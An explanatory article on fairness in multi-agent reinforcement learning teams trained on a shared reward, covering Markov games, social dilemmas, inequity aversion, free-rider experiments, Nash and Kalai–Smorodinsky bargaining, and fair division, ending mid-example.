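# Fairness within AI teams that learn from a shared reward

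## Teams that learn from one shared reward

Fairness within AI teams concerns how the gains and burdens of joint work are divided among learning agents. It is a topic in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error in the same environment. Designers often have every agent learn from a single team score, so no agent can gain by working against its teammates. Training can still leave one agent with the successes and another with the burdens.

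Most formal work on this problem dates from 2019 or later, and most of it uses small simulations of chasing, foraging or cooking. Researchers have since used shared-reward training on language models too. In *s^3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four agents, all copies of one language model, on a single team reward. The agents developed complementary roles even though nobody assigned them roles or a leader.

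### The learning problem

An environment's *state* is a full description of it at one moment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a running example in which robots move about a grid and collect items. The state in this task lists where every robot and item is and which items remain. Each agent receives an *observation*, which may be the whole state or only the part within its field of view. It then chooses an *action*, which in this task is to step in one of four directions, try to collect an item, or do nothing. Robots can collect an item only if their skill levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items need several robots at once.

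The actions that all agents take in one step form the joint action. The joint action changes the state, each agent receives a number (its *reward*) and a new observation, and the loop starts again. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, and the policies of all the agents together make up the *joint policy*. Early in training the agents act more or less at random. They then adjust their policies to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

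$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, combines these parts in one model. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $R_i(s, a)$ for each agent $i$. The transition function gives the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier ones.

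The definition allows any relationship between the agents' reward functions. Two agents whose rewards always add up to zero are opponents. If all the agents have the same reward function, the setting is fully cooperative. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the cooperative field by that condition. In the paper's general model, each agent may see only its own part of the world, so agents with identical interests may still have to act on different information.

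Albrecht and colleagues give two reasons for not training a single controller for the whole team. With three foraging robots that have six actions each, a central controller must choose among 216 joint actions at every step, while separate agents each choose among six. In some applications, such as search and rescue, the robots may also have no contact with a central controller.

### Who receives which reward

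Under *individual reward*, each agent learns from its own result. In the foraging task, each robot that took part in collecting an item receives 1 and the rest receive 0. Under *shared reward*, every robot receives 1 whenever any robot collects an item. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) formalizes shared reward as $u_i(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every agent $i$, so each agent's only objective is the team's expected return $J$ under the joint policy $\pi$.

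In an intermediate design, the environment produces a *reward vector* $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ with one entry per agent, but every agent learns from the sum of the entries. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains organisations of language-model agents this way. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. Rewards come from particular agents' tool use, so each agent could in principle have its own stream of rewards, but training uses the total across the organisation.

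For the learning algorithm, a shared reward and a summed vector come to the same thing. They differ in the record they leave. With a vector, an analyst can go back and check who made each capture or bore each cost. With a bare team score, the analyst has to reconstruct this from other logs, if there are any. The team reward that Jha and colleagues use is a bare score:

$$R = S\left(1 - \lambda \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right)$$

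Here $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the amount of text agent $i$ generated, in tokens, $NL$ is the total allowance for the team of $N$ agents, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A successful team that uses half its allowance receives 0.875. In a team of four, this reward is the same whether each agent uses half its share or two agents use all of theirs and the other two use none.

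Designers still have good reason to share the reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports a test in a simulated kitchen where only one chef can supply the ingredients. The researchers kept the reward terms and the team total fixed and changed only who received credit for intermediate steps. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit. When only the acting chef received it, the supplier stopped supplying ingredients because it had no share in the credit for later steps, and the team's return fell to 0.4. Jha and colleagues also found that individual rewards undermined cooperation among their language-model agents.

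*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), however, found that individual reward outperformed shared reward in its drone missions. It explains that, as the number of agents grows, a team score carries less information about whether a particular drone helped. The gap narrowed where rewards were easy to get. The drone and chef findings are probably compatible, because a drone could earn rewards through its own actions, whereas the supplying chef's work led to a reward only through a partner.

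### Two robots and one machine

A small example shows what a shared reward leaves open. Two robots, A and B, have one machine between them. In each round the team earns 1 if exactly one robot operates the machine, and 0 otherwise. Operating costs the operator 1 in wear and brings the other robot 2, so the individual results are −1 and 2, which add up to the team's 1. (If both robots or neither try to operate it, both results are 0.)

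This is one of the simplest Markov games, with two agents, two actions each and a single state. Game theorists call it a repeated normal-form game. The policies can still depend on earlier rounds, so the robots can alternate.

| Arrangement over 100 rounds | Robot A | Robot B | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always operates | −100 | 200 | 100 |
| A and B take turns | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Under individual reward, neither robot has a reason to operate the machine in a given round, since operating brings −1 or 0 and staying idle brings 0 or 2. Shared reward gives them a reason to, because each robot receives 1 whenever exactly one of them operates, and this is the most either can get in a round. But the team total is 100 in both rows of the table, so the robots have no reward-based reason to prefer taking turns to having a fixed operator, or to leave either pattern once they have settled into it.

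The shared reward gives no reason to treat A and B as separate parties. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) makes this point formally in its taxonomy: if the members of a team have one reward and one utility function (a rule for how much each outcome is worth), the problem can reduce to a single-agent one. On that view, A and B are parts of one agent, and it is pointless to ask which is better off. The question matters only to someone who tracks their results separately and has a reason to care about them. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) gives a practical reason. A fleet of service robots can complete every request while one robot stands idle for the whole episode, which wastes that robot's capacity and leaves more work for the others.

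### Coordinating fairly

Research on fairness among learning agents has mostly examined whether agents cooperate or defect when their own interests conflict with the group's. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) instead ask whether agents that already have an incentive to work together learn to coordinate effectively and fairly. A team can be effective without being fair. In the robot example, a fixed operator is exactly as effective as taking turns. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also distinguishes fairness from effectiveness, defining fairness by how returns are distributed rather than by their total.

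To say what "fairly" means, Grupen and colleagues start from research on algorithms that make decisions about people. Suppose a lender's program approves a loan ($D = 1$) or refuses it ($D = 0$). Let $Z$ be a *sensitive variable*, a feature of the applicant, such as race or gender, that should not affect the decision. *Demographic parity* requires that

$$P[D = 1 \mid Z = z] = P[D = 1 \mid Z = z'] \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

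The approval rate must be the same in every group. Equivalently, $D$ and $Z$ must be statistically independent, so knowing an applicant's group doesn't help predict whether the loan was approved.

Parity either holds or fails. *Mutual information* gives a matter of degree instead, by measuring how strongly two variables depend on each other:

$$I(X; Y) = D_{KL}(P_{XY} \,\|\, P_X \otimes P_Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

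In the right-hand form, $H(X)$ is the *entropy* of $X$, the uncertainty about its value, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $Y$. Mutual information is therefore how much knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. The middle form expresses the same quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a kind of distance, between the actual joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when they are independent.

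Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, who come from two groups of equal size. The uncertainty about each decision is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If both groups have an approval rate of 50%, knowing an applicant's group doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information between group and decision is 0. If the rates are 75% and 25%, knowing the group leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. If one group always gets the loan and the other never does, the mutual information is 1 bit.

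Grupen and colleagues apply this to teams by replacing loan decisions with rewards and the applicants' groups with the agents' identities. They call the resulting requirement team fairness. Features that affect performance, such as an agent's top speed, do not count as sensitive.

### The pursuit-evasion task

In their test case, three pursuers try to catch one evader. The state consists of the position and heading of all four, and a pursuer's action is its next heading, which it follows at full speed. Only the pursuers learn. The evader uses a fixed rule that pushes it away from the pursuers, most strongly from the nearest, and where possible along the middle of the widest gap between two of them.

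The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step, so a quick capture is worth more than a slow one. A capture on the hundredth step yields a total of 50 − 9.9 = 40.1 before discounting. Grupen and colleagues train the pursuers under two conditions. With individual reward, a pursuer gains only from its own captures, so the pursuers compete. With what they call mutual reward, every pursuer receives the sum of the reward vector. The vector still shows which pursuer made the capture. For example, (0, 0, 1) means that the third pursuer did.

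Wang and Xie use a similar chase, but each predator's reward at every step is minus its distance from the prey. A predator that stays close to the prey and drives it towards a teammate would score well under this reward but get no credit in a record of captures.

Speed represents skill, and the evader always moves at 1.0. A faster pursuer can chase it down alone, but pursuers that are no faster than the evader have to work together, for instance by closing in from several sides. The researchers lower the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes, then test the finished policies at a series of fixed speeds. On an open plane, an evader at least as fast as its pursuers could run away forever. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, explains that the edges of the arena wrap around to prevent this. An agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other,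 so pursuers that miss the evader can regroup and try again.

The three pursuers have the same speed and range of actions, and differ only in their identity labels. A lasting difference in who makes the captures therefore cannot come from unequal ability. Such a difference appeared under mutual reward, when two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards the third.

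## Telling a shared-reward team from a social dilemma

In a *social dilemma*, each agent does better for itself by defecting, for example by shirking a costly task or taking more than its share, but all the agents do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Dilemmas and shared-reward teams can both end with one agent doing most of the work, so a designer can't tell which problem they have from unequal results alone. The two problems differ in the agents' incentives and so need different remedies, because agents that share a reward already have a reason to cooperate, while agents in a dilemma must be given one.

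### A test for the motive to defect

The test is whether one agent can raise its own reward while lowering the team's when the behaviour of all the other agents is held fixed. If it can, it has a motive to work against the team. Its "own reward" here is the number it learns from, which may differ from the number an analyst records for it.

Take two robots that may each work or idle. A robot that works adds 4 units of value, which the two split equally, and bears a private cost of 3. If both work, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. If only one works, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the idle robot gets 2. (A's payoff comes first in each cell.)

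| | B works | B idles |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A idles** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Idling *dominates* working, meaning it earns a robot more reward whatever the other robot does. If B works, A gets 2 by idling and 1 by working. If B idles, A gets 0 by idling and −1 by working. When A stops working while B carries on, A gains 1 and the team's total falls from 2 to 1, so the robots have a motive to defect. Both idle and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had worked.

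If each robot instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 2 if both work, 1 if one works and 0 if neither does. Working is then the dominant strategy, because it adds 1 to A's reward whatever B does. A can no longer raise its own reward while lowering the team's, since the two rewards are the same number.

If only one robot can work at a time, this becomes the earlier single-machine example, where the shared reward is 1 whichever robot works. Sharing the reward removes the motive to defect but doesn't settle which robot bears the burden.

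Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out the general conditions for two players. Let $R$ be each player's payoff when both cooperate and $P$ when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets $S$ (for "sucker"). The game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

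and if at least one of two motives is present: greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The two robots, with $R = 1$, $P = 0$, $T = 2$ and $S = -1$, meet every condition and have both motives. That makes their game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

A single choice between cooperating and defecting is a poor model of agents that act for hundreds of steps. Leibo and colleagues therefore introduced *sequential social dilemmas*, Markov games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies. They train policies that cooperate to different degrees, play them against one another, and check whether the returns satisfy the inequalities above.

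Wolfpack, one of the two test games, resembles the pursuit-evasion task. Two wolves hunt a prey, and both earn the team reward if the second wolf is close by when the first touches the prey. The payoffs turned out to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the pursuit-evasion task under mutual reward, by contrast, every pursuer received the reward for every capture, however far away the pursuer was.

Much of the later work uses two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean waste out of a river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never grows back once agents have eaten all its apples. In both games, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

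These games are dilemmas under individual reward, but researchers can also run them with a shared reward. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such environments, includes both individual and common reward among its standard training methods. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise compares its method with selfish agents and with agents that each receive the average of everyone's rewards. Whether a team playing Cleanup faces a social dilemma therefore depends on the reward each agent learns from.

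A game can also look like a social dilemma from its rules without being one. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found this in a game where five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, divided among all five, so red seems the selfish choice and green the cooperative one. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when its neighbours eat the new ones. When the researchers mixed cooperative and defecting policies in different proportions, agents generally did better for themselves by cooperating, and the team's total was highest with one defector.

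The same study treats the distance between a dilemma and a team as a matter of degree. Each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Agents are fully selfish when each keeps all of its own reward ($s = 1$). At $s = 1/n$, each of the $n$ agents receives an equal share of the total, which is a team reward. The *self-interest level* is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate.

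For the two robots, the threshold is 2/3. If B works, A gets 1 by working and $2s - (1-s) = 3s - 1$ by idling. If B idles, A gets $2 - 3s$ by working and 0 by idling. Working is better in both cases when $s$ is below 2/3, so at $s = 0.6$ the dilemma is gone. But if only one robot can work, the worker receives 0.2 and the idle robot 0.8, so each still gets more when the other works. At $s = 0.5$ both receive 0.5, whichever robot works.

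*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) found that in simple games like these, large groups sometimes have to share almost all their rewards before cooperating is in each member's interest. The apple games required less sharing. With seven agents, a full team reward means $s \approx 0.14$, but Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level at 0.29 to 0.33 for their version of Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Cleanup.

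Sharing rewards got the agents to cooperate, but it did not divide the work evenly. In a recording of Cleanup made before the agents shared rewards, three of them cleaned the river at the start of the episode and left to eat once apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and ate no apples. The work could be divided even less evenly in Harvest, where seven agents coordinated so poorly that they collected less than a single trained agent could alone. Willis and colleagues point out that under a team reward, all seven would be better off if one did all the harvesting and the other six stayed in an empty corner.

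A version of the test also works during training. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* compares two gradients for each agent, the directions in which a small policy change would most increase its own return and the collective return. It counts a conflict when they point in broadly opposite directions:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[R_i] \cdot \nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{col}}] < 0$$

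Here $\theta_i$ stands for the adjustable parameters of agent $i$'s policy, and $R_{\text{col}}$ is the average of the individual returns. If every agent learns from $R_{\text{col}}$, the two gradients are identical and cannot conflict. The researchers trained four agents this way in Cleanup. One learned to monopolize the apples while another mainly cleaned, though the researchers had also started some agents nearer the waste and others nearer the apples.

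### Fairness as a motive to cooperate

In research on social dilemmas, fairness has mostly been a way to get agents to cooperate. The best-known example dates from 2018. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal results, and built it into the reward of learning agents:

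$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i b_i - \beta_i a_i$$

$$b_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j)$$

Here $b_i$ is how far agent $i$ is behind the others and $a_i$ is how far it is ahead, each averaged over the other $N-1$ agents. The $\alpha_i$ term penalizes an agent for being behind, and the $\beta_i$ term penalizes it for being ahead. The researchers liken these penalties to envy and guilt. In the apple games, rewards arrive at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which rewards count for less over time.

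In the two-robot dilemma, if B works, A still gets 1 by working but now gets $2 - 3\beta$ by idling, because A would be 3 ahead. A therefore does better to work if $\beta$ is above 1/3. If B idles, working gives A $-1 - 3\alpha$, which is even worse than before. Guilt therefore makes mutual work stable, but working is not a dominant strategy, and when both robots idle, neither gains by switching to work alone.

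The experiments, which used five agents, are consistent with this. Ordinary learning agents failed in both apple games. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, but only if enough of the group had it. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to sustain cooperation, because it fined agents that took too much. Each fine reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so the group lost much of its reward to punishment. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the agents with guilt were "quite exploitable".

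This kind of cooperation can be unequal. In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents consistently did large amounts of cleaning. Hughes and colleagues wanted to explain how individual agents come to act for the good of the group. A shared reward takes this for granted, so it was not a relevant comparison for them.

More recent research looks more closely at how the burden is shared. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in Cleanup with several kinds of concern for others. The most productive agents were rewarded for the others' average result as well as their own. Together they collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with a form of inequity aversion divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but collected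 about 12% fewer apples in total.

Its success depended on how the agents compared themselves with one another. When they compared actual rewards, an agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though the cleaner would soon have apples too. A strong penalty for being ahead led agents to stop eating altogether. In the version that worked, each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then used the same predictions to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do, including what they were likely to earn next. This stopped working when agents could see only part of the map.

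Mohamed and colleagues also used a game called Escape Room, in which at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. The researchers then had the agents keep a running record of who had gained in the past. This spread the lever-pulling among the agents, but the group's return fell to about a quarter of the best possible because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

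A fairness motive can also encourage defection. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three, so a comparison of raw sentences makes the betrayer look like the one treated unfairly.

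The researchers found a similar effect in Harvest, where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners faced such a large penalty for being behind that they stopped moving. Another method rewards agents for keeping their raw rewards level with the group's average, even when they earn different amounts per apple. This gave the low earners a reason to attack, and they used a beam to knock high earners out of the game for a while to narrow the gap.

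Their main correction is to judge each agent by its position within its own range of results:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the agent's running total of recent rewards, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that total has reached so far. On this scale the betrayer scores 1 and his partner 0. In Harvest, the corrected methods removed the targeted attacks and left both groups cooperating. Demir and colleagues tested the rescaling together with changes to how strongly each type of agent weighs fairness and to what agents know about one another, so the results can't separate its effect from theirs.

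Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, want one objective to secure cooperation and divide its results fairly. They argue that maximizing the total can produce very unequal outcomes, and have agents weigh the logarithms of one another's payoffs instead, which makes losses to the worst off count for more. If each player gives the other's log-payoff a weight $\alpha$, mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is stable from

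$$\alpha = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

Logarithms require positive payoffs. Adding 2 to all the robots' payoffs gives a log threshold of about 0.26, compared with 0.5 if each robot weighs the other's plain payoff. Adding 3 raises the log threshold to about 0.32, so the result depends partly on the constant added.

Inequity aversion has no effect on agents whose rewards are identical. Every difference $r_j - r_i$ is zero, so both penalty terms are zero, even when the agents do unequal amounts of work. To influence who does what, a designer would have to compute the penalties from the reward vector instead.

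The reasons for wanting fairness also differ. In a social dilemma, fairness can raise the group's total reward by getting agents to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. A shared-reward team cooperates whether or not the results are fair, so its designer needs some other reason to want fairness. Making the results more equal might leave the team's total unchanged, as when two robots take turns at a machine, or it might lower the total.

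### One selfish member in a fair team

A shared reward removes the motive to defect only for agents that learn from it. A team might also include an agent whose owner has reprogrammed it to minimize its own delays. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines how such a *free rider* affects a team that is trying to be fair.

The main experiments use a game for six agents. At each of 100 steps, one unit of a resource becomes available, and every agent either claims it or yields. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If $m \geq 2$ agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and each claimer gets $(1-c)/m$. If nobody claims it, a built-in rule gives the unit to the agent that has collected the least. The cooperating agents share one objective, the mean of the amounts they have collected minus the standard deviation of those amounts, so they do best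 when they collect a lot and divide it evenly.

If all six always yield, each collects about 16.7 units. If one switches to claiming at every step while the rest still yield, it collects all 100 units and the others get nothing. The total is 100 in both cases, so a test based on the total would miss the problem, but the cooperators' score on the team's objective drops from about 16.7 to 0. If all six always claimed, each would collect only 1.7 units at $c = 0.9$. Each agent can gain by claiming, but all do worse if everyone claims, so one selfish member has brought back the dilemma. It profits because the others hold back for the sake of the worst off.

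With $c = 1$, a cooperator that contests the free rider's claim only destroys the unit. Savcı proves (Proposition 1) that for any $c < 1$ the worst-off cooperator does better on that step by contesting. If it yields, it gets 0 and the free rider, as the sole claimer, gets 1. If it contests, each gets $(1-c)/2$, which is more than 0 and less than 1. At $c = 0.5$, each gets a quarter of the unit and the other half is wasted.

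Contesting constantly would be wasteful when every agent is cooperating, so the agents must work out from one another's behaviour whether anyone is free riding. Savcı trained a policy that uses *attention*, a neural-network method for weighing several pieces of information against each other. Each agent considers how much every agent has collected and how often each has claimed. During training, the cooperators faced a growing pool of free riders, each of which had learned to exploit an earlier version of the cooperators' policy.

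To test a finished team, Savcı froze its policy and trained a new free rider against it. The *free-ride factor* is the free rider's share of everything the agents collected, divided by its fair share:

$$\rho = \frac{N \sum_{i \in D} u_i}{n_D \sum_i u_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is what agent $i$ collected, $D$ is the set of free riders and $n_D$ is the number of free riders. With one free rider among six agents, a value of 1 is exactly fair and a value of 6 means the free rider took everything.

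| Team | Resource delivered with no free rider | Free-ride factor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize a welfare score that favours the worst off | 100% | 6.0 |
| Attention policy | 98% | 1.2–1.5 |
| Central allocator that gives each unit to the worst off | 100% | 1.0 |

The welfare-maximizing team learned to yield and lost everything to the free rider. Another published fairness method also reached 1.0, but only because all its agents claimed at every step. With no free rider present, claiming at every step wasted 90% of the resource at $c = 0.9$.

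The attention policy's result depends on a free rider that responds to punishment. The trained free rider hardly claimed in the first three-quarters of an episode, then claimed on about 65% of the remaining steps, when the others had little time left to retaliate. A simple program that always claims did much better, with a factor that rose from 1.28 at $c = 0.3$ to 3.93 at $c = 0.9$. Savcı describes the protection as deterrence rather than immunity. As $c$ approaches 1, a cooperator gets almost nothing for contesting.

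Savcı also gave the welfare-maximizing team the same training against free riders. Against the harder of the two opponents, the team's factor was 1.60 at $c = 0.3$ and 4.76 at $c = 0.9$, somewhat worse than the attention policy's. Savcı attributes the difference to the objective, but the team also used a simpler network, which could explain some or all of it.

Larger teams had more trouble with a lone free rider. When Savcı applied the six-agent policy to a team of 24 without retraining, a lone free rider reached a factor of 8.8 at $c = 0.9$. The policy still worked well when one agent in every six was a free rider, so the difficulty is in detecting a single free rider among many agents. In a team of 48, the cooperators barely reacted for the first 30 steps.

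The defence also depends on the rules of the game. When Savcı changed them so that the richest claimer always wins, a poor agent gained nothing by contesting, and the factor rose to about 5.5. Proposition 1 covers only a single step, and Savcı leaves open which strategies are stable over the whole game. The original game is also not fully decentralized, because when nobody claims, the built-in rule always gives the unit to the worst-off agent.

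## Telling it from bargaining and from dividing resources

Agents in a social dilemma each decide for themselves whether to cooperate. If they could make a binding agreement before acting, choosing which agreement to make would be a *bargaining problem*. If a designer instead handed out the work and the gains directly, choosing how to divide them would be a problem of *fair division*. Both fields have exact definitions of a fair outcome, but they assume that the parties have separate stakes, which agents with a shared reward do not have.

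### The bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) modeled two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. The *feasible set* contains every pair of payoffs they could reach by agreement, and the *disagreement point* is the pair they get if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing.

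Suppose each of the two robots with one machine has an owner who receives that robot's individual results. In each round, the robot that operates the machine gets −1 and the other gets 2. By varying how often each robot operates it, the owners can reach any average payoffs $x$ for A and $y$ for B that add up to 1, from (−1, 2) to (2, −1). They could also use a lottery, since Nash allows a fair bargain to be a random draw over who gains. If the owners can't agree, the machine stands idle and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

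Nash asked what a reasonable solution to any such problem would have to satisfy. In Kıbrıs's terms, there are four conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other feasible agreement makes one party better off without hurting the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same payoff.
- *Scale invariance*: the agreement doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either party's payoff scale.
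- *Contraction independence*: if some possibilities disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the solution.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, it picks the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\max_{(x,y)} \; (x - d_A)(y - d_B)$$

Here $(d_A, d_B)$ is the disagreement point. The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such a point would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line $x + y = 2$. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Since (1, 1) also belongs to the original set, contraction independence makes it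 the solution there too.

For the robots, $y = 1 - x$. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the product is $x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x = 0.5$. Each owner then gets 0.5 per round, the same as from taking turns.

Now suppose A's owner could earn 0.4 per round by using the robot elsewhere. The product becomes $(x - 0.4)(1 - x)$, which is largest at $x = 0.7$, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. They would reach these payoffs if B operated the machine in 17 of every 30 rounds and A in the other 13. The robots are equally good at the job, but A gets the lighter duty because its owner has a better alternative.

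Contraction independence is the disputed condition. Suppose the disagreement point is again (0, 0), but B's battery lets it operate in at most half the rounds. Taking turns is still possible, so Nash's rule still gives each owner 0.5. But the most A can get without pushing B below 0 falls from 1 to 0.75, which A gets when B operates in half the rounds, A in a quarter and neither in the rest.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes this into account. They replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition: if new possibilities open up without changing the best the other party could hope for, a party should not end up with less. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the highest payoff each party could get while the other still gets at least its disagreement payoff. The rule picks the best agreement at which both parties achieve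 the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

$$\frac{x - d_A}{a_A - d_A} = \frac{y - d_B}{a_B - d_B}$$

With the battery limit, A gets about 0.43 and B about 0.57, which is 57% of the most each could get. In the two versions without the limit, the rule gives the same results as Nash's, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

### What a shared reward removes

If the robots learn from a shared reward, the only possible payoffs in a round are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both bargaining rules select (1, 1). The robots can get (1, 1) in every round with a fixed operator or by taking turns, so neither rule favours one arrangement over the other. This is because, as Kıbrıs explains, the theory treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however different they are physically. Critics have objected to this feature of the theory.

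The robots also have no outside options of their own. If A earned 0.4 elsewhere and the designer added this to the team score, B would receive it too. A can stop operating, but threatening to do so gives it no leverage, because it would lose any reward that B lost.

Bargaining theory does apply to the people or firms behind the agents. Suppose the robots belong to two firms, and each firm pays for its own robot's wear. The firms can negotiate how to divide the work, and the engineers then treat the agreed split, such as 17 rounds to 13, as a requirement.

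Firms can also pay each other. Nash showed that when money is a good measure of both parties' payoffs, the solution gives each the same profit from the agreement. In the version with an outside option, A could operate the machine in every round if B's owner paid A's owner 1.7 per round. A's owner would get −1 + 1.7 = 0.7 and B's would get 2 − 1.7 = 0.3. Each firm would be 0.3 better off than without an agreement, even though one robot does all the work. An unequal division of roles can therefore be acceptable to everyone with a stake in it if someone compensates the party that bears the burden.

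A negotiated result also depends on facts about the parties that a team reward doesn't contain, including their attitude to risk. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff $t$ that the country will charge on imports from the Union. With payoffs of $1-t$ for the Union and $t$ for the country, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with a payoff of $\sqrt{t}$, the tariff falls to 1/3, or to 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The country therefore has a reason to hide its risk aversion, and a negotiator has to consider whether stated preferences are true.

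### Dividing a stock of goods or tasks

Fair division involves a set of things to divide, claimants who value them differently, and a procedure for deciding who gets what. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, traces the first formal model to Hugo Steinhaus in 1948, in which claimants divide a cake that they can cut anywhere. Later work also covers items that nobody can split, such as classrooms, and tasks such as household chores and deliveries.

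The field has two classic standards. Let $v_i(S)$ be the value that claimant $i$ places on a bundle $S$, $M$ the whole stock, $n$ the number of claimants and $A_i$ the bundle that $i$ receives. An allocation is *proportional* if everyone gets at least $1/n$ of the total value by their own valuation:

$$v_i(A_i) \geq \frac{v_i(M)}{n} \quad \text{for all } i$$

It is *envy-free* if nobody values another claimant's bundle above their own:

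$$v_i(A_i) \geq v_i(A_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with three claimants and four goods. A bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Claimant 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Claimant 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

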